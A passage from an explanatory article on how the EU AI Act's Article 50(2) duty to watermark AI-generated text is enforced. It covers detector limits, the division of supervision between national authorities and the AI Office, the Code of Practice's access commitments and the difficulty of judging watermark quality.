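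A watermark detector does not have the same bias, because it checks for a key rather than a style. Its results may still differ between languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite tests in which both text quality and detectability varied across 11 languages.

The authority with the tenant's email could use a classifier at most as a source of leads. If the classifier flagged hundreds of emails from customers of the same software firm, the authority would have a reason to test the firm's chatbot. The evidence for a breach would come from that test, so a classifier error would lead to an inspection of the firm but not a fine.

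### Who enforces Article 50

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use.

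The AI Office supervises the best-known chatbots, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build theirs on their own models, though the Commission calls the Office's role limited. A national authority supervises the letting agent's chatbot, because the software firm uses another company's model. If a fault in that model leaves the answers unmarked, the national authority can hold the software firm responsible, but the explanation would have to come from the model's developer, whose own chatbot the AI Office supervises. The two bodies would therefore have to work together.

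Signatories of the Code have agreed to give an authority their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection systems if it makes a reasoned request. An authority with that access could carry out part of the audit that Nemecek and colleagues want, including checking how the company assigns its keys. The public might learn little from it, because EU law protects the trade secrets that authorities see in their investigations. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, because authorities start out knowing less about how they comply.

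Judging a watermark's quality will be harder than finding that a mark is missing. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories to the Code test their systems using internal benchmarks and industry practice. An authority can repeat the measurements, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies what error rate makes a watermark inadequate. The Commission could impose binding common rules if it found the Code inadequate, but it assessed the Code as adequate as recently as July.

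No case under Article 50(2) appears to be public as of early December 2026. The duty has applied to new systems for four months and to older ones for a few days, and authorities can investigate for a long time without announcing it. The easiest first cases would be against providers that add no mark or offer no detector, because an authority can prove either without deciding how good a watermark has to be.
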